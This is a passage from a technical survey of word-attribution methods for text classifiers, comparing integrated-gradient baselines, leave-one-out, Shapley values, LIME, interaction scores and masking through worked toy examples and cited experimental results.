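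Integrated gradients can still exaggerate one word. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function f = min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. The two values grow in proportion from a zero baseline, so x₁ is always smaller and gets all the credit. Yet setting either value to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. If the two values stood for words, the top-word share would be 100% for a model that relies equally on both. Shapley values give each one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective, but a score of 0 for the second word is misleading for someone who wants to know what the model relies on.

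"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" proves that, among methods that integrate gradients along a path, only the straight-line path always gives interchangeable features equal scores. The proof takes the baseline as given, but the choice of baseline can change the scores as much as the choice of path.

### How the baseline changes the top word's share

A linear model might give "superb" a value of 3 and "the" a value of 0.5 along the weight direction. If the baseline token has the value v, integrated gradients gives "superb" a score of 3 − v and "the" a score of 0.5 − v.

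| Baseline value v | Score of "superb" | Score of "the" | Share of "superb", one "the" | Share of "superb", twenty "the"s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 86% | 23% |
| −1 | 4 | 1.5 | 73% | 12% |
| 2 | 1 | −1.5 | 40% | 3% |

The model is the same in every row, and every row satisfies completeness. With a baseline of 2, "the" even becomes the top word in the two-word text. The last column stands in for a longer text, where a small offset on each ordinary word adds up until "superb" holds almost none of the total. (Twenty "the"s in a row are not much of a review, but twenty ordinary words with similar values would have the same effect.)

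When words interact, the baseline can also determine which word gets the credit. Sarpong and Commey use the example f = x₁x₂, with both inputs equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets half the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), the second feature gets all of it, because only that feature changes between the baseline and the input. They consider each result valid for its own baseline.

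Expected gradients, a variant that Sarpong and Commey describe, averages over many examples from the training data instead of using a single baseline. In a linear model, this gives the same scores as using the average example as the baseline. The scores then depend on the choice of data instead of the choice of baseline.

### Zero vector, padding token or mask token

A black image is a natural "no information" input for an image model. Text has no equivalent, and researchers disagree about what to use. The usual candidates are a vector of zeros, the padding token that fills unused positions when a model processes texts of different lengths, and the mask token that hides words while training models like BERT.

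Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using an all-zero embedding vector as the baseline. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, which in the limit would shrink to zero. They concede that a zero vector isn't a valid input to a text model, but found that it worked well. Their text experiments used a question classifier and a translation system, both of which predate BERT.

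They also want the output at the baseline to be near zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the prediction. This can conflict with neutrality. If f is the probability that a review is favourable, an output near zero means that the model classifies the baseline as clearly unfavourable. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019) instead describes a baseline whose prediction is uncertain, which for two classes means a probability near one half. Using a single logit as the output avoids the conflict, because a logit of zero corresponds to a probability of one half.

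Objections to the zero vector soon followed. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) applied integrated gradients to question answering, found no clear pattern in the scores, and suggested, as speculation, that the zero baseline was the cause. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) objects more specifically, mainly to the padding token. Training never adjusts its embedding, so it could happen to lie close to that of a word with a definite meaning. The mask token is trained to stand in for any word, so its embedding should ideally be about equally close to all of them. In his tests on sentiment classifiers, integrated gradients did much better with the mask token than with padding.

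Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, also prefer the mask token, but they suspect padding for the opposite reason, namely that training may have changed its embedding. They measured the model's output for inputs made up entirely of one baseline token:

| Input made up of | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
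| Padding tokens | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

The mask token comes close to zero for texts of 25 tokens or more, but padding doesn't at any length. Neither is neutral for very short texts, where a single word is most likely to dominate.

A later comparison found the opposite. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) studied a RoBERTa-based model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. They tested zeros, the mask token, padding and the average embedding as baselines on four collections of tweets, film reviews and personal stories. The mask token did worst on both of their faithfulness measures. The differences were small but statistically significant. They chose zeros, partly because that baseline usually gave the output closest to zero.

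The two sides tested different models on different tasks, so both results could be right. A baseline that works for one classifier may not work for another, so a study that reports a dominant word from integrated gradients should at least try a second baseline.

Madsen and colleagues make a more basic objection, arguing that replacing a word with a baseline token is meaningful only if the model saw such replacements in training. Otherwise, the model's new output shows how it extrapolates to an unfamiliar input, and the difference from the original output doesn't measure the word's role. By this standard, zero vectors and arbitrary masks fail. Their own language model, Steerling-8B, passes because it was trained to restore text with anywhere from none to all of the tokens masked.

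BERT classifiers fall in between. BERT's initial training includes masks, but only on about 15% of tokens, and later training for a task such as sentiment usually includes none. A sentence made entirely of masks is therefore unfamiliar to the classifier, though a sentence with one mask is less so. Many LLMs have no mask token at all. For these models, Enguehard suggests padding, and Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest padding or zeros. Madsen and colleagues would accept either substitute only if training had given it the right meaning.

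This argument seems right, but it doesn't establish how large the error is for an ordinary classifier. Even with a familiar baseline such as the mask token, integrated gradients also uses slopes at points that were not in the model's training inputs, such as the vector halfway between "superb" and the mask token. Madsen and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the token outright and measuring the change in the logit.

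### Choosing the output to explain

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) tests eight versions of integrated gradients on planted tokens whose importance is known in advance. The versions differ in the baseline, the number of steps, and whether the model output being explained is a logit or a probability. Two saliency maps labeled "integrated gradients" may therefore come from different calculations.

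With a single logit, switching from the logit to the probability p multiplies every token's slopes by the same factor, p(1 − p), so each token's share stays the same in gradient times input and the gradient norm. This factor is 0.105 in the toy example and almost zero for a very confident prediction. If colours are scaled to the largest score in the dataset, the reviews that the model is surest about will therefore look nearly blank.

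When each class has its own logit, the top word can change depending on whether the scores explain a logit or the probability. Suppose "film" adds 2 to both the positive and the negative logit, and "superb" adds 1 to the positive logit only. For the positive logit, "film" gets 67% of the total score. For the probability, "film" gets 0 and "superb" gets 100%, because raising both logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. Explaining the probability, or the difference between the two logits, better shows why the model predicted one class over the other.

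In integrated gradients, the factor p(1 − p) also changes along the path. For example, a classifier might have a single logit of 4a + 4b², with a = b = 1 and a baseline of zero. Each word gets 4, or half the total, when the target is the logit, but the first word gets 70% when the target is the probability. Both words add the same amount to the logit overall, but the first adds more of it early in the path, when p is still far from 1 and p(1 − p) is larger.

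### From an embedding to one score per word

Gradient times input equals the length of the embedding times the length of the gradient times the cosine of the angle between them. If two words have the same gradient and their embeddings point the same way, but one embedding is twice as long, the word with the longer embedding gets twice the score. The doubled score is correct for a model that adds up the raw embeddings. But if a network first rescales each embedding to a fixed length, the original length doesn't affect the output, and gradient times input is exactly zero for every word. Transformers contain normalisation steps that do something similar, so a low score may reflect where in the network someone took the gradient.

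A token's score also depends on how the method combines the dimensions of its embedding. Integrated gradients produces a score for each dimension, and researchers usually add these up, as *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* does. Suppose one token has scores of 2 and −2 in its two dimensions, and another has 1 and 0. Adding gives 0 and 1, so the second token has 100% of the total. Taking the norm gives 2.83 and 1, so the first has 74%. Adding preserves completeness and the sign, but the norm still counts large effects that would cancel out in a sum.

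Some words consist of several tokens. RoBERTa splits "unmotivated" into three, and Aghababaei and colleagues add up the scores of the pieces. This can create a dominant word or remove one. If "superb" has a score of 2 and each piece of "unmotivated" has −1, "superb" is the top token with 40% of the total absolute score, but after merging, "unmotivated" is the top word with 60%. If one piece had scored 2 and another −2, the two scores would have canceled out.

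An example from Enguehard shows why comparisons should use whole words. In "this is junk food cinema at its greasiest", standard integrated gradients puts "gr" among the top 20% of tokens, while his own method puts "ea" there. The two methods disagree when compared by token, although both highlight part of "greasiest".

Negation causes a similar problem within phrases. Aghababaei and colleagues found that in "not lazy", the word "not" often gets most of the score. They therefore use a grammatical parser to group related words and give each group the sum of its scores. Before drawing the map, they also set to zero any score whose sign disagrees with the overall prediction, and they hide every score below the average. In the running example, removing the disagreeing scores would erase "thin" and raise the share of "superb" from 75% to 100%. The map becomes easier to read, but it no longer shows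 everything the method found.

### Interpolated points that are not words

The vectors on the straight path between a baseline and a real embedding usually don't correspond to any word. To address this, discretized integrated gradients replaces the straight path with steps through the embeddings of real words. Sinha Roy and Kundu argue that those steps can be uneven and can stray far from both ends. They instead mark evenly spaced points on the straight line, choose a word near each point, and adjust its embedding so that each of its numbers moves steadily from the baseline to the input. The adjusted embedding may no longer belong to a real word, which partly defeats the purpose of using real words.

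In the reported results, the new method does better than the two older ones on most comparisons. One measure, comprehensiveness, is the fall in the prediction after masking the 20% of tokens with the highest scores. A larger fall suggests that the highest-scoring words are ones the model uses. For DistilBERT on SST-2, comprehensiveness was 0.389 for the new method, 0.301 for the earlier word-based path and 0.248 for the straight path. But the new method also uses the mask token as its baseline, while the earlier word-based method uses padding, so part of the gain may come from that difference.

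Enguehard's results make this more likely. When he used the mask token in both older methods, the ordinary straight path scored 0.445 on the same kind of model and dataset, against 0.384 for the path through words. He concludes that this weakens the case for word-like paths. The word-based paths also approximate the integral less accurately. On SST-2, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the correct total was about 25% for Sinha Roy and Kundu's version and 33% to 44% for the earlier one.

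### Changing one word at a time

Enguehard's concern is with the sentence as a whole. Standard integrated gradients moves every word away from the baseline at once, so halfway along the path the model receives a blend of all the embeddings with the baseline, which may mean something quite different from the original text. His sequential integrated gradients keeps all the other words at their real values and moves only the one it is scoring:

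SIGᵢ = (1/N) · Σⱼ (eᵢⱼ − mⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(e⁽ⁱ⁾ + α(e − e⁽ⁱ⁾))/∂eᵢⱼ dα

Here m is the embedding of the mask token, e⁽ⁱ⁾ is the real text with only word i masked, and N is a single number that rescales all the scores in the text. The method repeats the calculation for every word.

Enguehard compared it with standard integrated gradients on three sentiment datasets (SST-2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes) and three models. Both methods used the mask token and 50 steps. The sequential method had higher comprehensiveness in seven of the nine combinations:

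| Model | SST-2, standard | SST-2, sequential | IMDB, standard | IMDB, sequential | Rotten Tomatoes, standard | Rotten Tomatoes, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.534 | 0.564 | 0.341 | 0.331 |
| RoBERTa | 0.405 | 0.440 | 0.441 | 0.404 | 0.354 | 0.361 |
| BERT | 0.345 | 0.392 | 0.302 | 0.364 | 0.307 | 0.390 |

Gradient times input scored far lower than either, for example 0.092 for BERT on SST-2. Saturation would explain this, although gradient times input also implicitly uses a baseline of zero instead of the mask token.

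The formula suggests a simpler explanation for the sequential method's success. Apart from the rescaling and the error in the integral, the method is leave-one-out deletion with a mask token. Only one word changes along each path, so by completeness the sum for that word equals f(e) − f(e⁽ⁱ⁾), the difference between the output for the real text and the output with the word masked. One extra run of the classifier per word would give this difference exactly, without gradients. Enguehard states the equality but doesn't include leave-one-out in his comparison. Comprehensiveness also favours a method that scores words by masking them, because it measures what happens when the top-scoring words are masked.

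Applied to f = min(1, 2a + 0.2b), with words absent rather than masked, the sequential method gives the first word 0.8 and the second 0, so the top-word share rises from 91% to 100%. For f = x₁x₂, removing either word lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each word gets 1 before rescaling and the scores sum to 2. The scores no longer add up to the difference in output between the real text and a fully masked one. If two words are redundant, both can get 0, as in other deletion-based scores.

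The sequential method is also slow. Scoring 2,000 IMDB reviews for BERT took about five days on one GPU. Enguehard therefore recommends using fewer steps for long texts. On SST-2, the sequential method with 10 steps still beat the standard one with 250 (0.373 against 0.352), with about the same amount of computation.

Aghababaei and colleagues did not find the same advantage with their agency model. They used a zero baseline for both methods, and the sequential version was better only on comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to about ten tokens. The sequential version took 4.66 seconds per short tweet, compared with 0.45 seconds for the standard method.

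## How deletion-based scores share credit between words

Sequential integrated gradients takes many gradient steps to compute the change in output when a single word is removed, which one extra run of the classifier would give directly. Deletion-based methods instead run the classifier on texts with words removed. They need only its outputs, so they also work on commercial models whose parameters are secret. Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values all compare outputs for versions of a text with different words missing. The three methods agree if every word adds a fixed amount to the output. When words interact, the methods split the credit differently and can disagree about whether a text has a dominant word.

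### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out scores a word by how much the output falls without it:

LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Scoring a text of n words takes n + 1 runs of the classifier. For the toy model's logit, the scores are the weights, 3 for "superb" and −1 for "thin", and the top-word share is 75%. Many tools explain the probability instead. Removing "superb" lowers the probability from 0.881 to 0.269, so its score is 0.612. Removing "thin" raises the probability to 0.953, so its score is −0.072. The top-word share is now 89.5%, although the model and the text are the same.

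With gradient times input, switching from a single logit to a probability left every word's share the same, because it multiplied all the slopes by one factor. With deletion, the switch can change the shares, because deletions are large changes and each one covers a different stretch of the curve. In the toy model, removing "superb" crosses the steep middle, while removing "thin" moves along the flat top.

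When the probability is close to 1, deleting a strong word can also have little effect on it. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, describes a medical note with two warning signs, either of which would justify immediate care. Removing one lowers the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943. With two classes, the log-odds are the logit, so anyone who has the probability can calculate the logit.

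Deletion-based scores can divide credit between words only if the classifier reports enough decimals. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) examined Jev, a commercial model that receives a text with a list of options and returns a probability for each, rounded to two decimals. A reported 1.00 means only that the log-odds are above about 5.3. Brom removed words, or short spans in longer requests, and compared the rounded probabilities. This was enough to establish that at least one word or span mattered in 60% to 70% of decisions, but to identify the one that mattered most in only 17% to 21%.

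Leave-one-out also requires choosing how to remove a word. Delaunay compared deleting words outright with replacing them by a mask placeholder that was not used in training the models he tested. On one task, removing randomly ranked words lowered the prediction by 0.195 on average with deletion and by 0.297 with placeholders. The placeholder itself evidently disturbs these models, so a leave-one-out score that uses it would include some of that disturbance.

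### Shapley values

Leave-one-out can find a dominant word but can miss redundant evidence, as two Portuguese requests to a voice assistant in Brom's study show. An open-weight model called Laya classified a question about the time difference between California and New York with a probability of 0.997, and the word "horária" (the "time" in "time difference") accounted for 0.995 of it. Laya classified a request for notifications about calendar events with a probability of 0.9999. No single deletion changed that decision, and leave-one-out finds almost nothing in the request because the evidence is redundant.

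Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a jointly earned sum among the players who earned it. Here the players are words, and v(S) is the classifier's output when only the words in the set S remain. The score of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. In other words, one adds the words to an empty text in every possible order, records how much the output changes when word i arrives, and averages over the orders.

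Suppose a text contains two praise words, and the classifier outputs 1 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. Removing just one of them leaves the output at 1, so leave-one-out gives both words 0. In the Shapley calculation, whichever word is added first raises the output to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5.

When a text contains negation, deletion scores and Shapley values can disagree about a word's sign. Suppose a classifier outputs 0 for "not", −1 for "bad" and 0.5 for "not bad". Removing "not" lowers the output from 0.5 to −1, for a score of 1.5, and removing "bad" lowers it to 0, for a score of 0.5. In the Shapley calculation, "not" contributes 0 when added first and 1.5 when added second, which averages 0.75. "Bad" contributes −1 or 0.5, which averages −0.25. Both methods give "not" 75% of the absolute total, but only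 deletion gives "bad" a positive score. In this phrase, "bad" does support the favourable reading, since "not" on its own is neutral. The Shapley value is negative because it also counts the effect of "bad" without "not", which is not the text being explained.

The table adds two games. Its last column gives the interaction, which is the output with both words, minus the two outputs with each word alone, plus the output with neither.

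| Game | Neither, first, second, both | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 |
| "not", "bad" | 0, 0, −1, 0.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 and −0.25 | 1.5 |
| Both words are necessary | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| Exactly one word counts | 0, 1, 1, 0 | −1 and −1 | 0 and 0 | −2 |

Shapley values always add up to the difference between the output for the full text and the output for the empty one. Leave-one-out scores can add up to a different amount, such as 0 for the redundant praise words, which together raise the output by 1, or 2 when both words are necessary. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, explains that removal measures whether a word is necessary in the full text, whereas the Shapley value divides up a total. But averaging can hide a word's effect. In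 the bottom row, each word changes the output by 1 whenever it is added, upwards in one order and downwards in the other, so its Shapley value is 0.

Redundancy can also make a weak word look dominant. Suppose a third word adds 0.2 to the output of the praise-word game, whatever else is present. Leave-one-out scores each praise word 0 and the third word 0.2, so the third word gets 100% of the total. The Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, which gives the third word 17%.

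Because the calculation starts from an empty text, the classifier's output for that text affects the scores. The toy model gives the empty text a probability of 0.5, and the Shapley values for the probability are 0.532 for "superb" and −0.151 for "thin". The top-word share is 78%, which is closer to the logit's 75% than the leave-one-out share was. Real classifiers may be less neutral on an empty text. Brom fine-tuned Laya on Portuguese requests and then had it choose among five options without seeing a request. Its choice matched its decision on the actual request in 41.9% of cases, compared with 20% by chance, and it usually picked whichever option had been most common in training. If the empty text already favours the predicted class, less is left to divide among the words.

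Computing exact Shapley values for a text of n words requires running the classifier on all 2ⁿ sets of those words, which is 512 runs for nine words and over a million for twenty. For longer texts, researchers often sample sets and estimate the scores with a weighted regression called KernelSHAP.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also fits a regression, but with different weights. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the standard implementation for a text with d different words:

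1. Draw a number s between 1 and d at random, choose s of the words at random, and delete every occurrence of them.
2. Run the classifier on the shortened text and record its output y.
3. Repeat this to get about 5,000 shortened texts, and give each a weight that falls as more words are missing.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts y from which words are present. Its coefficients are the scores.

The weight of a version with s words missing is exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / 2ν²). The bandwidth ν controls how quickly the weight falls, and its default is 0.25. The regression minimises

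Σ πₖ (yₖ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼ zₖⱼ)² + λ‖β‖²

Here πₖ is the weight of version k, and zₖⱼ is 1 if word j is present in it and 0 otherwise. The last term discourages large coefficients, but it has almost no effect with 5,000 versions of a text of a few dozen words.

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that, for linear models that represent a text by TF-IDF weights, a word's LIME score is roughly its coefficient in the model times its TF-IDF weight. These weights are higher for words that are frequent in the text and rare in the collection. If the product is far larger for one word than for the others, LIME correctly shows that word as dominant.

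Sometimes a word scores higher than another because its TF-IDF weight is larger. In a collection of 999 reviews, a word that appears in 9 of them has a rarity factor of 5.6, and a word that appears in 499 has one of 1.7. If "superb" is the rare word and "good" is the common one, and both have the same coefficient and appear once in the review, "superb" scores about 3.3 times as much. This difference is faithful to the model, since the TF-IDF weights are its input.

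The theorem covers models whose output is linear, such as the logit of a logistic regression. LIME normally explains the probability, which is not linear, so the theorem does not rule out distortions like the jump from 75% to 89.5% in the toy example. Mardaoui and Garreau show that the scores converge as the number of shortened texts grows, but the number their bound requires includes the factor e^(10/ν²), which is about 10⁶⁹ at the default bandwidth. The case for using 5,000 shortened texts therefore rests on experiments.

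They also know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. In one of their examples, the score for "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

The weights also affect the scores of redundant words. For a text with nine different words, LIME gives a version with one word missing a weight of 0.97 and a version with eight missing a weight of 0.03, and it draws both kinds equally often. KernelSHAP gives the two groups equal total weight. A redundant word is likely to appear without its partner only when most words are missing, and those versions have little influence on LIME's scores.

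In the praise-word game, a regression that gives all four versions equal weight assigns each praise word 0.5, the same as its Shapley value. If the weights are instead 1 for the version with both words, 0.5 for each version with one, and 0.1 for the version with neither, each praise word gets only 0.2. As the weight of the version with neither approaches zero, the scores approach those of leave-one-out.

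### When either of two words is enough

Delaunay tested these differences on decision models that work like Jev but have public weights. He gave each model a routine medical note and an instruction to classify the note as needing immediate care if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt", so he knew in advance which words were important. He then removed words from the note but not the instruction, and checked how many of the g code words were among the g highest-scoring words. The results pool four models, with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and count only the cases in which the model followed the instruction.

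| Rule | Cases | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 22 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two | 28 | 71% | 89% | 100% |
| Any of three | 28 | 64% | 57% | 100% |
| Both of two | 26 | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The pattern matches the one in the small games. Leave-one-out works when a word is necessary and often fails when another word can replace it. It still found most of the redundant code words, probably because removing one shifted the probability slightly. LIME's low weight on nearly empty texts may explain its results, but Delaunay used his own version of LIME and did not test this explanation.

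One of Delaunay's more realistic notes shows how the choice of method affects dominance. A patient has been seizing for over five minutes and has very low blood pressure with cold, clammy skin, and the model gives a probability of 0.968 for immediate care. Delaunay lists five high-scoring words for each method, and "seizing" has 61% of their total score with leave-one-out, 55% with LIME and 39% with KernelSHAP. A reader of the leave-one-out map could easily conclude that the decision depends on one word.

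The KernelSHAP map gives its second-highest score, 0.22, to "emergency", from the phrase "presents to the emergency department". But removing that word from the full note lowers the classifier's output by only 0.03. The word may score highly because it suggests urgency in texts where almost every other word has been deleted. The classifier's output on such texts is weak evidence of how it treats the full note.

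Without planted rules, the methods' results were closer. Using the smallest model, Delaunay measured how far the prediction fell when he removed the highest-scoring words. The average fall was 0.591 for leave-one-out and 0.658 for KernelSHAP on pairs of sentences, and 0.433 and 0.453 on medical notes. Leave-one-out did best at matching the clinical warning signs and the words that human annotators had highlighted. Delaunay attributes this to most notes having only one or two warning signs. Matching human highlights is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful.

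Brom's results are less favorable to leave-one-out. He scored each method's deletion order against all possible orders for the same request, from 0 to 1, where 1 means no other order lowers the log-odds faster. Exact Shapley values scored 0.05 to 0.23 higher than leave-one-out in every comparison. With Jev, rounding set most leave-one-out scores to exactly zero, so the order depended largely on how the software broke ties. He advises against using leave-one-out to rank words in short texts. But when full precision is available, it remains the simplest test of whether a particular word is necessary for the prediction.

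### Interaction scores

Shapley values give each word 0.5 both when either word is enough and when both are necessary. An interaction score separates the two cases, with −1 for redundant words and 1 for jointly necessary ones. In a longer text, the interaction between words i and j can depend on the other words present. The Shapley interaction index therefore averages it over every set S of the other words:

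Iᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

A negative interaction suggests that the words are redundant, and a positive one suggests that they work together. But the interaction is also negative when the words cancel each other out, as when the score is high only if exactly one of them is present.

Gradients can provide a similar score. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) apply integrated gradients a second time, to the scores from the first, to measure how much word j contributed to the score of word i. They call the method integrated Hessians, after the table of second derivatives it uses. Its scores add up to the same total as those of ordinary integrated gradients.

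In one example, two sentiment classifiers process "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A convolutional network trained from scratch classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. Its interactions were mostly negative and linked "movie" with both "not" and "bad". In another review, DistilBERT had a large positive interaction between "painfully" and "funny", although "painfully" might look like criticism on its own. The researchers picked these individual sentences as illustrations, but the interactions show information that one score per word leaves out.

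Saturation also affects interactions. If the toy model also had a weight of 3 for "excellent", the logit for "a superb, excellent film" would be 6. Each word adds 3 to the logit whether or not the other is present, so their interaction on that scale is 0. The probability is 0.998 with both words, 0.953 with one and 0.5 with neither, which gives an interaction of −0.41. The words are therefore independent pieces of evidence on the logit scale but look largely redundant on the probability scale. They are redundant for the final decision, since either one is enough. Because the interaction depends on the output used, a reader can't interpret the score without knowing which output it explains.

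Delaunay compared the two scales on the notes with several code words. The table shows how often the Shapley interaction index recovered the rule, with the right words and the right sign:

| Rule | Recovered from probabilities | Recovered from log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 82% | 100% |
| Any of three | 57% | 89% |
| Both of two | 100% | 92% |

He attributes the gain for redundant words to the log-odds undoing saturation near a probability of 1. He attributes the small loss in the last row to the logarithm magnifying small fluctuations near 0, where most of the outputs are when both words are necessary.

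### Unique, redundant and jointly necessary tokens

Delaunay put his rules in the prompt, while Brom trained his into the model by adding five invented tokens to Laya's Portuguese training data. One token decided a class by itself, either of two others indicated a second class, and the last two decided a third class only when they appeared together. The model learned all of these rules in three separate training runs. Brom then wanted to know whether different methods could distinguish these kinds of token based on the outputs.

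This plan worked only for the interchangeable tokens, because a model can follow a rule almost perfectly without its outputs having the pattern the researcher expected. Brom checked whether the exact outputs had the pattern that each rule should produce. The interchangeable tokens had it in every test text, but the single decisive token had it in only 35% to 38%, and the jointly necessary tokens in 3% to 6%. The decisive token pushed the probability so close to 1 that the computer stored it as exactly 1, which made it impossible to separate the token's own effect from its interactions. Each jointly necessary token had a typical effect of 2.4 on the log-odds even without its partner, though the joint effect was about 17.

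Brom therefore restricted his conclusions to redundant tokens. Each method had to assign one of four labels: unique, redundant, jointly necessary, or none of these. All but one used probabilities rounded to two decimals, as Jev's are.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.901 |
| HEDGE, which splits a text into ever smaller phrases | 0.889 |
| Sign of a simple difference: the token's effect in the full text minus its effect in an empty one | 0.773 |
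| Exact effects of words and pairs in an otherwise empty text, without rounding | 0.632 |
| Bayesian model of words and pairs | 0.300 |

The simple difference is useful because it needs only two comparisons per word. In the two-word games above, it equals the interaction. For redundant praise words it is 0 − 1 = −1, and for "not" in "not bad" it is 1.5 − 0 = 1.5. The exact effects in an otherwise empty text did worse than the interaction index even though they used unrounded outputs, which suggests that averaging over many versions of the text matters more here than precision. Brom suspects that the Bayesian model failed because rounding left its estimates too uncertain to rule out zero, but he didn't test this.

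These scores come from one model, one dataset of short requests and one artificial kind of redundancy. Real synonyms are rarely so interchangeable. But Brom found that looking at pairs is usually enough in short texts. For requests divided into at most eight units, a formula with one term per unit and one per pair explained a median of 86% to 93% of the variation in Laya's log-odds.

### Grouping words changes the shares

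All of these methods need a list of units to remove. LIME treats all occurrences of a word as one unit, so if "good" appears ten times in a review, all ten share one score. Brom used single words for requests of up to eight words and divided longer ones into eight spans. The top-word share can depend heavily on the choice of units.

Suppose the toy model processes a text with "superb" (3), "warm" (1) and "thin" (−1). If each word is scored separately, "superb" has 60% of the absolute total. If "warm" and "thin" form one group, their effects cancel and "superb" has 100%. The number of units also affects the shares, even when nothing cancels. Mohammadi gives the example of four pieces of interest and 45 others. If all 49 have scores of the same size, the four get 8% of the total. If each of the four scores ten times as much as each of the others, they still get 47%.

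In a working paper that he has since extended to models from 2026, Mohammadi measured this using prompts that give an LLM the price and travel time of two flights and ask it to choose one. He computed Shapley values for the log-odds of answering "A". With every word as a separate unit, the two prices and two travel times together received a median of 19.1% of the absolute credit for Qwen 3.8 27B, over sixteen versions of the question. The share stayed between 16.4% and 24.6% when he changed what replaced missing words or explained a probability instead of the log-odds.

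Larger units raised the share, because a price grouped with its neighbours is given their credit too, and because opposite effects cancel within a unit. In the most extreme case, Mohammadi kept the four values separate and pooled all the other words into one unit. That unit still received more than a third of the credit, leaving the four values less than two thirds. Pooling can also lower the share of the words left separate. In one of his constructed examples, where the words interact, their share falls from 2/5 to 3/8.

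A word with a small Shapley share can also have a large effect in the text as written. For another model, removing a single price or travel time from the complete question changed the log-odds by several times that value's Shapley score. The score is an average over versions of the question with different words deleted, and most of those versions lack many of the words that give a price its meaning.

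### The smallest set of words that is enough

Other deletion methods search for the smallest set of words that preserves the prediction by itself. For "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", that set is just "superb", which gives the toy model a logit of 3. The map then gives "superb" all the credit and leaves "thin" blank, although "thin" lowers the full sentence's logit by 1.

*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* uses the term hindsight bias for the mistake of concluding that a model ignored a word because its prediction survives without it. The paper's example is a network that decides whether a list of digits contains more 8s than 1s. A search for a small set of digits that preserves the answer always finds that one digit is enough. Yet the network is more than 99% accurate, which it could not be without counting both the 8s and the 1s. The small set shows which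 digits could support the prediction, but it leaves out most of the digits the network used.

The same paper proposes a method called differentiable masking. Small classifiers, one per layer, receive the model's internal activations and vote on whether to keep each token. If any of them votes to drop a token, a learned baseline vector replaces it, and the model runs again on the masked text. Training minimises the number of tokens kept, on condition that the new output stays within a set distance of the original:

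minimise Σ (number of tokens kept), subject to D(y ‖ ŷ) ≤ m for every text

Here y is the original output, ŷ the output for the masked text, D a measure of the difference between them, and m the allowed margin. A yes-or-no choice has no useful gradient, so training replaces each one with a random gate that can still be exactly zero. A token's score is its expected chance of being kept.

Using the same small classifiers for every text, with only the model's activations as input, guards against hindsight because the classifiers can't search each text for a lucky subset. When the researchers instead fitted a separate mask to each text, the results again resembled those of the ordinary search.

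In the digit task, the researchers could tell from the network's activations which positions it used. The masking method's scores matched those positions with a divergence of 0.00, against 0.27 for both the exact search and integrated gradients. For a BERT sentiment classifier, the method masked 46.3% of the tokens, and the F1 score rose from 37.9% to 38.3%. The method dropped articles, pronouns and punctuation, and kept strongly positive and negative words through more layers than neutral ones.

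The BERT result is weaker evidence than the result from the digit task, because nobody knew the right answer for BERT. The argument also has a gap, because the small classifiers are themselves trained networks and may learn from the activations that a token is dispensable even though the model's later layers still use it.

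## How one word can drive a concept score

Gradient and deletion methods give each word its own score. Researchers also score whole concepts, such as positive sentiment or abuse, and a single word can dominate those scores too. This is harder to notice because a concept score is a single number that doesn't show how much each word contributed.

Some concept scores measure how strongly a text expresses a concept, while others measure how much the concept affects a classifier's prediction. Most are calculated from a concept vector, a direction in a model's internal activations that represents the concept.

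### Concept vectors and projection scores

The simplest recipe needs two groups of example texts, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews. A model turns each text into a vector of activations h. Subtracting the average vector of the unfavourable group from that of the favourable group gives the concept vector v. The score of a new text is its projection onto v:

score = h · v / ‖v‖

A text scores higher the further it lies in the direction from the unfavourable examples to the favourable ones. The method assumes that the texts' other features, such as topic and style, are roughly the same in both groups and so cancel in the subtraction.

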